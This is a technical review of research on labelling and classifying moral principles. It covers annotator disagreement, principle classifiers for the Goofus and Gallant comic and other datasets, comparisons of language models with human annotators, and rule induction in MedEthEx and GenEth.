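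Al Nahian and colleagues could have run most of this test without recruiting anyone else. They already had three independent crowd responses for each of 400 of the panels that GPT-4o later labelled, from workers who had never seen its answers. The paper does not compare these responses with GPT-4o's labels. The comparison would be imperfect, because the workers saw the pictures and GPT-4o only read descriptions of them, but it would cover four times as many panels as the final human check.

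## Why people who share a verdict name different principles

When crowd workers chose different principles for the same panel (kappa was 0.54), Al Nahian and colleagues worried that the labels would be hard to learn from and turned to a language model. That makes sense if the workers were careless, but less sense if several principles fitted the panel, the caption left out something important, or the workers held different values. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from an agreement score, so they need a separate test for each.

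### Slips and overlapping principles

People sometimes choose a label that they would not defend later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens when people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task unrelated to morality. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each anonymised explanation, including their own, made sense.

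The annotators no longer stood by 11 per cent of their own explanations. Agreement on the labels (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when labels rejected by the annotators who chose them were removed. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels raises agreement. But even the strictest version had an average of 1.28 labels per pair, so the annotators accepted more than one answer for some pairs.

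The same procedure would work for principles. Suppose Goofus reads his sister's diary, and one annotator names honesty while another names respect. If the first annotator later withdraws honesty, naming it was a slip. If both accept both principles, the principles overlap. If each still rejects the other's choice, the disagreement has another cause. The researchers should include some randomly chosen principles as a control, because Schroeder and colleagues showed how readily people accept a suggestion.

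More than one principle probably applies to many acts. Machidon and colleagues point out that a harmful act can also be disrespectful, dishonest or a breach of trust. People also tend to favour certain kinds of reason. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations from the sentence task, and from a similar dataset, into eight kinds of reasoning. Even when four annotators agreed on the label, the overlap in their kinds of reasoning (1 means identical) averaged only 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other. In the second dataset, one annotator inferred the answer from background knowledge in 54 per cent of explanations, while two others did so in 20 and 16 per cent, although all three had labelled the same items.

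### Missing facts

Annotators have to assume details that a short caption leaves out, so two of them may name different principles if, for example, only one assumes that a boy knocked over his friend's blocks on purpose. Assumptions about intention can affect people's judgments more than the outcome does. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews experiments in which people judged a failed attempt to do harm more severely than an accident that did harm.

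To test for this cause, researchers could give the missing fact to a randomly chosen half of the annotators and see whether that half agree more. Asking people afterwards what they assumed is less reliable, as Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) found in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. They asked visitors to a website about a runaway train that would kill five people. About 89 per cent thought it permissible for a passenger to turn the train onto a side track, killing one person. Only 11 per cent thought it permissible to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train.

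The researchers then examined the explanations of 597 people who had judged the two cases differently. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or relied on assumptions not in the story, for instance that a man's body could not stop a train. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people make such assumptions because they cannot otherwise account for their judgements, though some may have pictured the scene that way.

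### Different questions

Annotators may also answer different questions without noticing. Malle distinguishes four kinds of moral judgement, which people base on different information.

| Judgement | Typical wording | Usually about | Main information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "That's bad" | Anything | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Norm judgement | "That's forbidden" | An intentional action, usually before it happens | The action |
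| Wrongness | "That was morally wrong" | An intentional action that someone has performed | The action and the person's state of mind |
| Blame | "He deserves blame" | A person, for an intentional action or an unintended result | The outcome, its causes, the person's intentions, and whether the person could have prevented it |

Suppose a boy breaks a window while playing ball where his mother told him not to. An annotator who thinks about what is forbidden will probably name obedience. Another who thinks about how much the boy is to blame may consider whether he could have foreseen the damage, and name carefulness.

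One experiment that Malle describes supports the distinction. In it, 65 per cent of people said it was permissible to switch a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of several. If "morally wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent of a second group should have called the switch morally wrong, but 49 per cent did. The first group explained their answers mainly by the consequences, while the second more often cited norms and what the person switching the train was thinking. Other studies found little or no difference between such questions. Malle suspects that they missed it because they asked about completed actions and used rating scales, but that explanation still needs a direct test.

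Randomly varying the wording of a dataset's question would test whether the wording causes some of the disagreement. The workers who labelled the comic in 2022 had to say which "social principle" an action upheld or violated. That question didn't specify whether to consider the rule, the boy's motive or the damage. If workers agreed more when asked "Which rule did he break?", the original wording would be responsible for some of the disagreement.

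### Different values

People may still disagree when they have the same facts and understand the question the same way. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) draws on value pluralism to argue that disagreement about morally ambiguous cases reflects legitimate differences in moral outlook, not only mistakes.

There is limited evidence that values explain people's choice of principle. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) studied 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled with the five moral foundations. The annotators agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness. This fits earlier research in which people across the political spectrum endorsed care and fairness, but fewer endorsed the other three. The pattern does not hold everywhere, though, since purity had the second-highest agreement among the students who labelled images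 for Condez and colleagues.

A proper test would measure each annotator's values with a separate questionnaire, then check whether the answers predict which principle the annotator chooses for the same items. Other researchers collected such information about the 23 annotators, including their politics and moral values, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to it.

### Reasons people cannot state

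Annotators may also not know what led them to a verdict. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this with three principles:

- Action: causing harm by doing something is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.
- Intention: harm that serves as the means to a goal is worse than harm that is a foreseen side effect.
- Contact: harming someone through physical contact is worse than doing so without it.

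The researchers wrote 18 pairs of dilemmas, six for each principle, in which the two versions differed only in the feature that the principle concerns. In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. They compared Evan with three other characters. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever (action), Dennis diverts the boxcar and the man falls in front of it as a side effect (intention), and Frank pushes the man by hand (contact).

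On a website, 332 people rated each choice from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the predicted direction for all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 17. Cushman and colleagues then showed people up to five pairs that they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to explain the difference. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it gave any factual difference that could account for the ratings, even one they had not intended. The table shows how they classified the 526 usable explanations, some of which fell into more than one category.

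| Explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to explain the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts or claimed to have made a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People's ratings followed the intention principle, but fewer than a third of their explanations could account for those ratings. When the cases differed in physical contact, people could usually identify that difference but were often unwilling to defend it. One person who had rated pushing a man as worse than dropping him with a lever wrote that "that view is hard to justify now".

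Five of the six intention pairs differed by half a point or less on average, so some people may have been trying to explain random variation in their ratings. But explanations still differed across the three principles after the researchers allowed for the size of the gap. A sufficient explanation also does not prove that the person reasoned that way at the time, since people can work out a principle afterwards.

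The train study had a similar result. Only 30 per cent of the 330 usable explanations were sufficient, and even among people who had read moral philosophy the figure was 41 per cent. Yet Hauser and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of verdicts across ages, religions and levels of education, so people can evidently share judgements that few of them can explain.

One possible explanation, from Cushman and Young (2011), is that these distinctions affect whom people see as having caused or intended the harm, and the moral judgement follows from that. People may not be applying the distinctions as moral rules at all, in which case someone looking for a moral rule behind the judgement would miss what produced it.

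To detect limited insight, researchers can give an annotator a controlled pair of cases that differ in one feature, see whether the verdict changes, and compare that feature with the principle the annotator names. The problem is probably smaller for the comic, because its annotators had to identify a lesson meant for young children rather than explain their own verdicts.

### Do models give the same reasons as people?

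Machidon and colleagues measured agreement on verdicts separately from agreement on reasons. They selected 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS, excluding any that a reader could settle from facts or wording alone. Three annotators from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background judged each item. The researchers gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models.

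Annotators who judged an everyday action wrong chose one or more of ten principles adapted from Ross's duties: avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, making amends, helping others, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. For items about duties, annotators judged whether an excuse was reasonable, then classified it as irrelevant, morally right, morally wrong or showing that the duty was impossible to fulfil. If the issue was moral, they could add principles from the same list. For items about justice, they chose a single reason, such as that a person deserved the treatment.

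The three commercial models agreed with the human majority on verdicts about as often as two people agreed with each other, which was 88 per cent of the time. The open models ranged from 79 to 86 per cent. Agreement on reasons was lower, especially where people could choose several principles.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two commercial models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday actions (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
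| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Classification of the excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason about justice (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In every row, a person and a model agree less than two people do, but the difference is always less than 0.1. The overlap score penalises anyone who chooses more principles. For example, if a person chooses only harm and a model chooses harm, respect and justice, the overlap is 0.33.

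However, the models favour some answers in ways that chance alone would not explain. For everyday actions, respect made up 25.7 per cent of the commercial models' choices of principle and 18.4 per cent of people's. People chose truthfulness and promise-keeping more often than the models did. For excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. There were only five annotators, so some of the contrast could come from their personal habits, like those Hong and colleagues found.

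In one item, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two annotators classified it as irrelevant, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues explain that the annotators considered whether the theft affected the duty to pay, whereas the models responded to the theft itself. The disagreement seems to come more from answering different questions than from holding different values. Clearer instructions might remove it, but the researchers tried only one set of instructions.

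### What to train on when the answers differ

The toll-booth item also shows that much depends on how researchers handle a split vote. The third annotator did not choose "irrelevant" and may have chosen "morally wrong".

| Treatment | Verdict label | Label for the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unreasonable excuse | Irrelevant |
| Distribution of answers | Unreasonable excuse: 100% | Irrelevant: 67%; morally wrong: 33% |
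| Modelling each annotator | Unreasonable excuse for all three | Irrelevant for annotators 1 and 2; morally wrong for annotator 3 |

The verdict is the same in each case, but the treatments favour different classifiers. Suppose one classifier gives "irrelevant" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.67, with the remainder on "morally wrong". The first has the lower loss when the training target is the majority label (0.01 against 0.40). It has the higher loss when the target is the distribution of annotators' answers (1.54 against 0.64), because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to an answer that one annotator in three chose.

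A distribution based on three votes is only a rough estimate, though. If 40 per cent of the population would choose "irrelevant", there is still a 35 per cent chance that it would get at least two of the three votes. An online forum can supply far more votes. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 684,360 comments from "Am I the Asshole". To stop models from recognising the posts, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each one and kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, or about 32 per dilemma.

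They then asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. When nearly all people agreed, the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was close to the human share. When people split almost evenly, even a panel that combined the models was off by about 30 percentage points. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

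Russo and colleagues also sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions but only 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Part of this contrast may arise because the same model answered repeatedly. One person asked 32 times would also give less varied answers than 32 different people. The comparison also combines explanations from people who reached opposite verdicts, which probably accounts for some of the variety in their values.

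The researchers made the models' answers more varied by giving them a few values to reason from each time, drawn at random according to how often people mention them on that topic. The average gap in verdicts fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. But the values came from the same comments used for the comparison, so the method still needs a test on new dilemmas.

Ren and colleagues instead modelled each of the 23 annotators. They fine-tuned BERT on the tweets and added a layer with separate weights for each person. The simplest version has three numbers per annotator, one added to each of the logits for "virtue", "vice" and "absent". If a tweet's logits are 0, 1.0 and 1.2 (invented numbers), the output is "absent". For an annotator whose numbers are 0, +0.3 and −0.3, the logits become 0, 1.3 and 0.9, and the output changes to "vice". A larger version learns a whole set of weights for each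 person.

| Model | Average F1 on individual annotators' labels |
|---|---|
| BERT with no information about the annotator | 62.6 |
| BERT with three numbers per annotator | 66.8 |
| BERT with a full set of weights per annotator | 72.8 |

The gain disappeared when the task required one label per tweet. Averaging the larger version's predictions for all 23 annotators gave substantially worse results than training BERT directly on the combined labels. Some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so the model had to predict how annotators would label topics they had never seen.

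Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement is something a model can learn rather than noise. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) similarly treats the way each annotator explains a label as behaviour for a model to learn. But annotators can differ predictably for reasons other than their morals. For example, one might mark most tweets as non-moral to finish sooner. The simplest model did about as well when the researchers replaced its learned numbers with figures based on how often each annotator used each label. The larger model may have learned something about people's values, but without the questionnaire data nobody can separate those values from labelling habits and differences in topic.

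### Error or information?

One argument for training annotators to agree is that they later disown some of their own labels. In the sentence task, annotators gave the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and for 129 of these, no annotator who chose the label later defended it. A model that learns the distribution of such labels learns the mistakes too. Those who want to keep the disagreement reply that majority voting discards the minority's reasons along with the mistakes, and that training annotators to agree may only teach them the researchers' definitions. Weber-Genzel and colleagues accept both points and want to remove errors while keeping the variation that annotators still defend.

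Their approach seems right for principle labels, but the remedy should depend on why annotators disagree. Researchers should correct slips, add missing facts and clarify vague questions before training, since a distribution of labels would preserve those faults. When several principles fit an action, the label should include all of them, and that label is the same for everyone. If annotators disagree because their values differ, it makes sense to keep the distribution or to model individuals or groups, since the disagreement reflects the annotators themselves.

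None of these treatments helps if people cannot say what led them to their verdicts. Collecting more explanations would show more accurately what people say about the intention principle, but most of those explanations would still fail to account for their verdicts.

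## Training and scoring a classifier that names the principle

A principle classifier works like a verdict classifier, but it chooses among all the principles on the list instead of between two labels. In 2022, Al Nahian and colleagues trained two versions of such a classifier on 617 of the comic's 772 labelled panels and tested them on the other 155. They ran the experiment with the list of 13 principles and again with the merged list of eight.

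### From panel to principle

The text-only version receives the crowd workers' description of the picture, the caption from the comic and the compliance flag. DistilBERT turns the description and the caption into separate vectors. A small network processes each vector, and the model joins the results and condenses them into a single vector, h. It then appends the flag, c, to h. A final layer computes one logit per principle, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The other version also uses a Vision Transformer, which supplies a vector for the picture itself.

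Because the flag enters just before the final layer, it can have only a limited effect. The logit for principle k is

z_k = w_k · h + u_k · c + b_k

where w_k, u_k and b_k are numbers set during training. The flag adds a fixed amount to each principle's logit, whatever the text describes. The model can therefore learn that caution, say, comes up more often in Goofus's panels than in Gallant's. It cannot learn to interpret the same sentence differently depending on whether the boy behaved well or badly.

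### Scores and baselines

Top-1 accuracy is the share of panels for which the model's most probable principle matches the label, and top-3 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the three most probable. The paper gives no baselines, but it lists the number of panels for each principle, so we can calculate the accuracy of always guessing the most common principles in the training data.

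| Correct answers out of 155 | 13 principles | 8 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1: text-only model | 50 (32.3%) | 54 (34.8%) |
| Top-1: model with pictures | 42 (27.1%) | 52 (33.5%) |
| Top-1: always the commonest principle | 27 (17.4%) | 31 (20.0%) |
| Top-3: text-only model | 82 (52.9%) | 96 (61.9%) |
| Top-3: always the three commonest | 69 (44.5%) | 77 (49.7%) |

The text-only model's first choice is clearly better than the baseline's, and is right on 23 more panels with both the 13-principle and the eight-principle list. Its advantage is less clear when the top three choices are counted. With 13 principles, the baseline always offers friendliness, respect and cleanliness. The model's top three include the right answer for 44 panels that the baseline gets wrong, but miss it for 31 that the baseline gets right. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.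 With eight principles, the split is 52 to 33, and the probability is about one in 20.

After related principles were merged, the model's first choice was correct on only four more panels, and the baseline also gained four, although Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that merging helps the model to tell the principles apart. On the 31 test panels labelled "sensibleness" after the merger, the model chose the right label 11 times before the merger and 12 times after it. Al Nahian and colleagues report a much larger improvement for this label, from 0 to 38.7 per cent, because they compare the two panels that originally had it with all 31. The other 29 had been labelled attentiveness, patience or caution.

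Merging labels can also raise a score without improving the model. If the 13-principle model confuses patience with attentiveness, its answer counts as correct once both are labelled "sensibleness". The researchers could have merged the labels in that model's outputs and compared its number of correct panels with the retrained model's 54.

Adding pictures lowered the score by eight panels on the longer list and two on the shorter one. Al Nahian and colleagues suspect that changes in the comic's drawing style made the pictures hard to learn from. But the difference may be due to chance. On the longer list, the scores for each principle show that the text-only model correctly classified at least 11 panels that the model with pictures got wrong, and misclassified at least three that the other got right. Even if the models differed on only those 14 panels, the text-only model's lead falls just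 short of statistical significance.

### Did the models beat people?

Al Nahian and colleagues also had crowd workers do the task from the text alone. The researchers chose one panel to represent each principle, and each worker ranked the three best principles for each of five panels. They conclude that their models outperformed people on every measure.

| | 13 principles, top-1 | 13 principles, top-3 | 8 principles, top-1 | 8 principles, top-3 |
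|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.9% | 36.9% | 23.5% | 49.0% |
| Text-only model | 32.3% | 52.9% | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| Text-only model, equal weight for each principle | 29.7% | 49.8% | 33.6% | 62.4% |
| Random guessing | 7.7% | 23.1% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The figure of 13.9 per cent seems to be a mistake, since the 13 scores it summarises average 16.3 per cent. The human scores also weight every principle equally, while the model's overall score weights common principles more heavily. Weighting principles equally for the model too makes the comparison fairer and lowers most of its scores slightly, but the model still leads.

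However, the model's lead over the workers does not show that it is better at recognising principles. It had learned from 617 examples of how the researchers grouped the answers, while the workers had only the names of the principles, and the name "sensibleness" does not suggest that the category includes patience. The model also received the compliance flag, whereas the paper describes giving people only the scene description and the caption.

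The workers and the model also answered questions about different panels. The human score for each principle depends on a single panel, so an odd label on that panel affects the score as much as a poor answer does. None of the 25 people who saw the cleanliness panel ranked cleanliness first on either list, although the model recognised about half of its 21 cleanliness panels. When 25 people all rank another principle above the labelled one, the label is probably wrong or the text leaves out something visible in the picture. Most of these labels came from only one worker.

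The friendliness score, by contrast, may overstate how well people recognise the principle. With eight principles, 96 per cent of people included friendliness in their top three for the friendliness panel. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that people may choose it by default when nothing else seems to fit. Someone who included it in their top three for every panel would have a perfect top-3 score for the friendliness panel, and the paper does not report how often people chose friendliness for other panels.

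The number of rankings is also unclear. The paper reports 625, but also says that 65 people ranked five panels each, which makes 325. That matches 25 rankings for each of the 13 panels. The experiment with eight principles would add 200, bringing the total to only 525.

People can agree closely on a principle when the task is well defined. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators assign 229 short descriptions of acts to five moral foundations, using written definitions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.895, far higher than in the studies of tweets, images and comics. The material was easier, because many of the acts came from examples psychologists had published to illustrate a single foundation. Still, the result suggests that the panels, the list and the lack of definitions contributed a lot to the low human scores in 2022. A fair comparison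 would show people some labelled examples first, then test them and the model on the same panels.

### Twenty-seven principles and two acceptable answers

For the 2025 corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on panels that GPT-4o had labelled with two ranked principles from the list of 27. The classifier names one principle per panel. Its answer is correct under strict scoring if it matches GPT-4o's first choice, and under relaxed scoring if it matches either choice.

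The paper lists 164 test panels, but the percentages fit a test set of 155, as they do for the verdict classifiers trained on the illustrated panels.

| Input, besides the flag | Strict: correct | Strict: F1 | Relaxed: correct | Relaxed: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 82 (52.9%) | 19.2 | 116 (74.8%) | 36.1 |
| Caption and scene description | 81 (52.3%) | 16.8 | 116 (74.8%) | 32.8 |

Al Nahian and colleagues write that the classifier did better without the scene descriptions under both kinds of scoring, and suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed it. But the difference in strict accuracy is one panel, and the relaxed accuracy is identical. The 95 per cent margin of error for the better strict score is about eight points in either direction:

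1.96 × √(0.529 × 0.471 / 155) = 0.079

The gap in F1 is no more convincing. F1 here is an average over the principles, so a rare principle counts as much as a common one. If a principle occurs in only one test panel, classifying that panel correctly can raise the principle's F1 from 0 to 100 and the average over 27 principles by 3.7 points, more than either gap in the table.

The low F1 is more informative than the comparison. The classifier would average 19.2 over the 27 principles if, for instance, it had an F1 of about 65 on eight of them and 0 on the other 19. It can therefore be right about half the time while failing to recognise many of the principles. The paper does not give scores for individual principles, so a developer cannot tell whether the classifier fails to recognise honesty.

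The paper also omits the number of panels per principle, which would give the majority baseline. Its MCC of 0.370 nevertheless allows us to calculate a minimum. With several classes, kappa is never higher than MCC when accuracy is better than chance. Putting MCC in place of kappa in the kappa formula therefore gives the lowest possible chance agreement:

P_e ≥ (0.529 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.370) = 0.25

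Chance agreement is a weighted average of how common the labels are, so it cannot exceed the share of the most common label. At least a quarter of the test panels must therefore have the same first principle, and a program that always named that principle would score 25 per cent or more. If all 27 principles were equally common, such a program would score about 4 per cent.

Principle classifiers' scores rose from 35 per cent in 2022 to 53 per cent in 2025, but the labels also changed, so the rise doesn't show that the classifiers improved. The earlier labels came from many people writing in their own words. The later ones came from GPT-4o answering the same prompt each time, which probably made them more consistent and easier to imitate. The later score measures how well the classifier matches GPT-4o, and human reviewers accepted only about 77 per cent of GPT-4o's individual labels. Some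 answers scored as correct are therefore ones that people would reject, and some scored as wrong may be acceptable, since more than two principles can fit a panel.

### An agent has no compliance flag

All these classifiers receive as input a flag for whether the boy behaved well, as did GPT-4o when it labelled the panels. The comic supplies this flag, but nobody has set it for a new action an agent is about to take, so a checker must itself determine whether the action violates anything.

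A verdict classifier could set the flag, but its mistakes would then affect the explanation too. On the illustrated panels, the best text-only verdict classifier was right 72.9 per cent of the time. If its errors were unrelated to those of the principle classifier, both would be right on only about 39 per cent of panels (0.729 × 0.529). A wrong flag could lower this further by changing which principle the classifier names. Neither paper reports how well a principle classifier does when the flag is left out or set incorrectly, although both tests would be easy to run.

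Running the classifier twice, once with each setting of the flag, would not solve the problem. Softmax divides all the probability among the listed principles, so the classifier always outputs one, even when none applies. For example, if an agent in a text-based game goes south and the flag is set to "violated", the classifier still outputs a principle, although going south violates none of them. A low top probability is not a reliable sign of such cases, because it can also occur when two principles both fit and split the probability.

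A more useful classifier would predict separately, for each principle, whether the action upholds it and whether the action violates it, so it could also answer "no" to every question. The comic does not have the labels needed to train such a classifier.

Data of roughly this kind exist for political writing. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used sentences from news articles and manifestos, labelled with 19 of Schwartz's values. About half of the sentences express none of these values. The original labels record separately whether each value is attained or constrained, much like a compliance flag for every value. Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels because they only wanted to detect which values a sentence expresses.

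Detecting values was difficult even when the models did not have to classify whether the values were attained. The best model, a fine-tuned BERT-style encoder, had an average F1 of 0.314. The best of three general language models had 0.241, but all three date from 2024 and early 2025 and were given no labelled examples, so newer models may do better. These scores are not comparable with those for the comic, because the texts, values and scoring differ.

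Offering "none" as an answer can also cause problems. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose the moral of each of 709 fables and short stories from five options. Like the comic, these stories mostly teach a single lesson. The wrong options included morals from fables with similar characters and morals based only on the story's opening. The researchers then replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options".

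| Model (2024) | Correct moral listed | "None of the other options" correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 30.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 17.3% |

Guessing would score 20 per cent in either version. The models had also judged each moral separately as true or false. Of the morals it later wrongly chose over "none", GPT-4o had judged about 21 per cent false, and Claude 38 per cent. The models had accepted the rest both times, so they were too quick to accept a moral even when "none" was not an option. Newer models have long since replaced these, but anyone using one to check an agent should test it on many actions that violate nothing.

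### Fine-tuning or prompting

A large language model can name the principle directly, as GPT-4o did when it labelled the comic, so a developer may no longer need to train a small classifier. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Yeste and Rosso's trained encoder beat much larger models that worked only from instructions. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuned BERT was better than prompted models at identifying moral foundations in tweets and Reddit comments. But *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompting a language model to score all the values at once outperformed fine-tuned models across several domains and theories of value.

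One likely reason is that a fine-tuned model does best on text similar to its training data. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that some of their encoder's advantage comes from this similarity. An agent will often encounter situations unlike those in any training set, which favours the larger model unless the developer can collect suitable labels.

Definitions may help either kind of model. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short texts that define the values and explain how to distinguish similar ones, then added two of these to each input. This raised the average F1 of every model by 0.013 to 0.030. When they chose the two texts at random, the encoder they tested still gained nearly as much, apparently because it learned the definitions during training. Gemma 3, a general model without such training, benefited reliably only from texts relevant to the sentence. Al Nahian and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions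 of the 27 principles but do not describe giving them to the BERT classifier. Testing this would take little effort, but a gain of this size would be hard to detect with 155 panels, whereas Yeste and Rosso tested their models on 14,569 sentences.

Whether models surpass people depends partly on how researchers determine the right answer. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared three models of 2024 and 2025 with nearly 700 annotators who had looked for moral foundations in more than 100,000 texts. They did not simply take the majority answer as correct. They used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is, and then how likely each foundation is to be present:

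P(present | answers) ∝ P(present) × the product of P(each answer | present)

Suppose that authority occurs in 20 per cent of texts, and that each annotator marks it in half of the texts that express it and in 10 per cent of those that do not (invented numbers). If one annotator out of three marks it, the two sides of the calculation are:

Present: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

Absent: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065

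The probability that the text expresses authority is then 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.065), or 28 per cent. If two annotators mark authority, the probability rises to 78 per cent. A majority vote would label the first case "no" and the second "yes", without recording the uncertainty in either.

By this method, the models typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4 per cent of the foundations that were present, while people missed 52.7 per cent, but they raised more false alarms (16.1 against 10.1 per cent). This seems to contradict *The Moral Gap*, in which prompted models missed 58 to 90 per cent of cases for the hardest foundations. The two studies used different models and comparisons, and Skorski and Landowska note that models appear to miss more when a single annotator's mark is enough to count a foundation as present.

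The method assumes that each text has one true answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. When annotators disagree because their values differ, it can wrongly rate those who hold a minority view as unreliable. It also counts the language model as another annotator, so the model is scored against answers it helped determine.

The study by Machidon and colleagues has the best design for comparing how people and models choose principles. Both followed the same instructions and received no compliance flag, so for everyday actions they had to decide for themselves whether an action was wrong before explaining why. The researchers also compared people with one another, so they did not have to treat any single answer as correct. People's choices overlapped slightly less with a model's than with another person's, which is a more modest finding than the claim that models outperform people.

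The researchers also measured how far each model's overall use of the reasons differed from people's. For each reason, they took the absolute difference between its share of the model's choices and its share of people's choices, then averaged these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's reasons differed considerably more from people's. Keeping promises accounted for much of the difference between people and models in general. People chose this principle most often when judging excuses, at 26.9 per cent of their choices, and the models used it far less. A developer who picked a model by its verdicts alone could therefore end up with one that rarely identifies a broken promise as the reason an action was wrong.

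## Inferring principles from verdicts

Every principle classifier described so far learned from labels that people or a language model supplied. Researchers can do without these labels by collecting only verdicts and then searching for principles that reproduce them. This way nobody has to explain their judgements, which helps because people often cannot say what led to them.

### Scoring duties and searching for a rule

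*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good (here, improving the patient's quality of life) and respecting autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

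Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. Subtracting the second set from the first gives +4, +4 and −3. The program learned from this case and three others. The verdicts were based on the views of the project's ethicist and two published bioethicists.

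| Refused treatment and reason | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic; religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Medicine that only eases a virus's symptoms; false rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life; denial of the cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth; depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

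The autonomy difference is −3 if the refusal is fully autonomous and −2 if something such as a false belief has influenced it. The other two differences can each be 0, 2 or 4, so there are 18 possible cases.

No weighted sum of the duties fits these verdicts if all the weights are positive. With weights h, g and a, accepting the antibiotic refusal requires 4h + 4g < 3a, so h + g must be less than 0.75a. Trying again with the chemotherapy requires 2h + 2g > 2a, so h + g must be greater than a. Anderson and colleagues rejected weights as too limited, although a later review, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), describes MedEthEx as using them.

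The team used inductive logic programming instead. As Dyoub and colleagues explain, this kind of program starts with background knowledge and with positive and negative examples. It looks for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, within limits that researchers set on what a rule may contain. The rule MedEthEx found for trying again was:

autonomy ≥ −2, and either harm ≥ 1 or good ≥ 3

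The health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and trying again could either prevent any harm or greatly improve the patient's life.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a later program that finds such rules. One of its dilemmas is whether a car should take over from its driver. The program starts with a rule that covers every example, then tightens it. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist's verdict is to leave the driver in control. Compared with taking over, this action scores the same for avoiding collisions and keeping in lane and two points more for autonomy, so the case is (0, 0, 2). Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, (0, 0, −2), which the program excludes by requiring a difference in autonomy of at least −1.

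In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The positive example is (0, 2, −2) and the negative one is (0, −2, 2). The existing rule gets both wrong, so the program adds a condition and an alternative:

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both. The ethicist then has to add a relevant feature or widen a scale.

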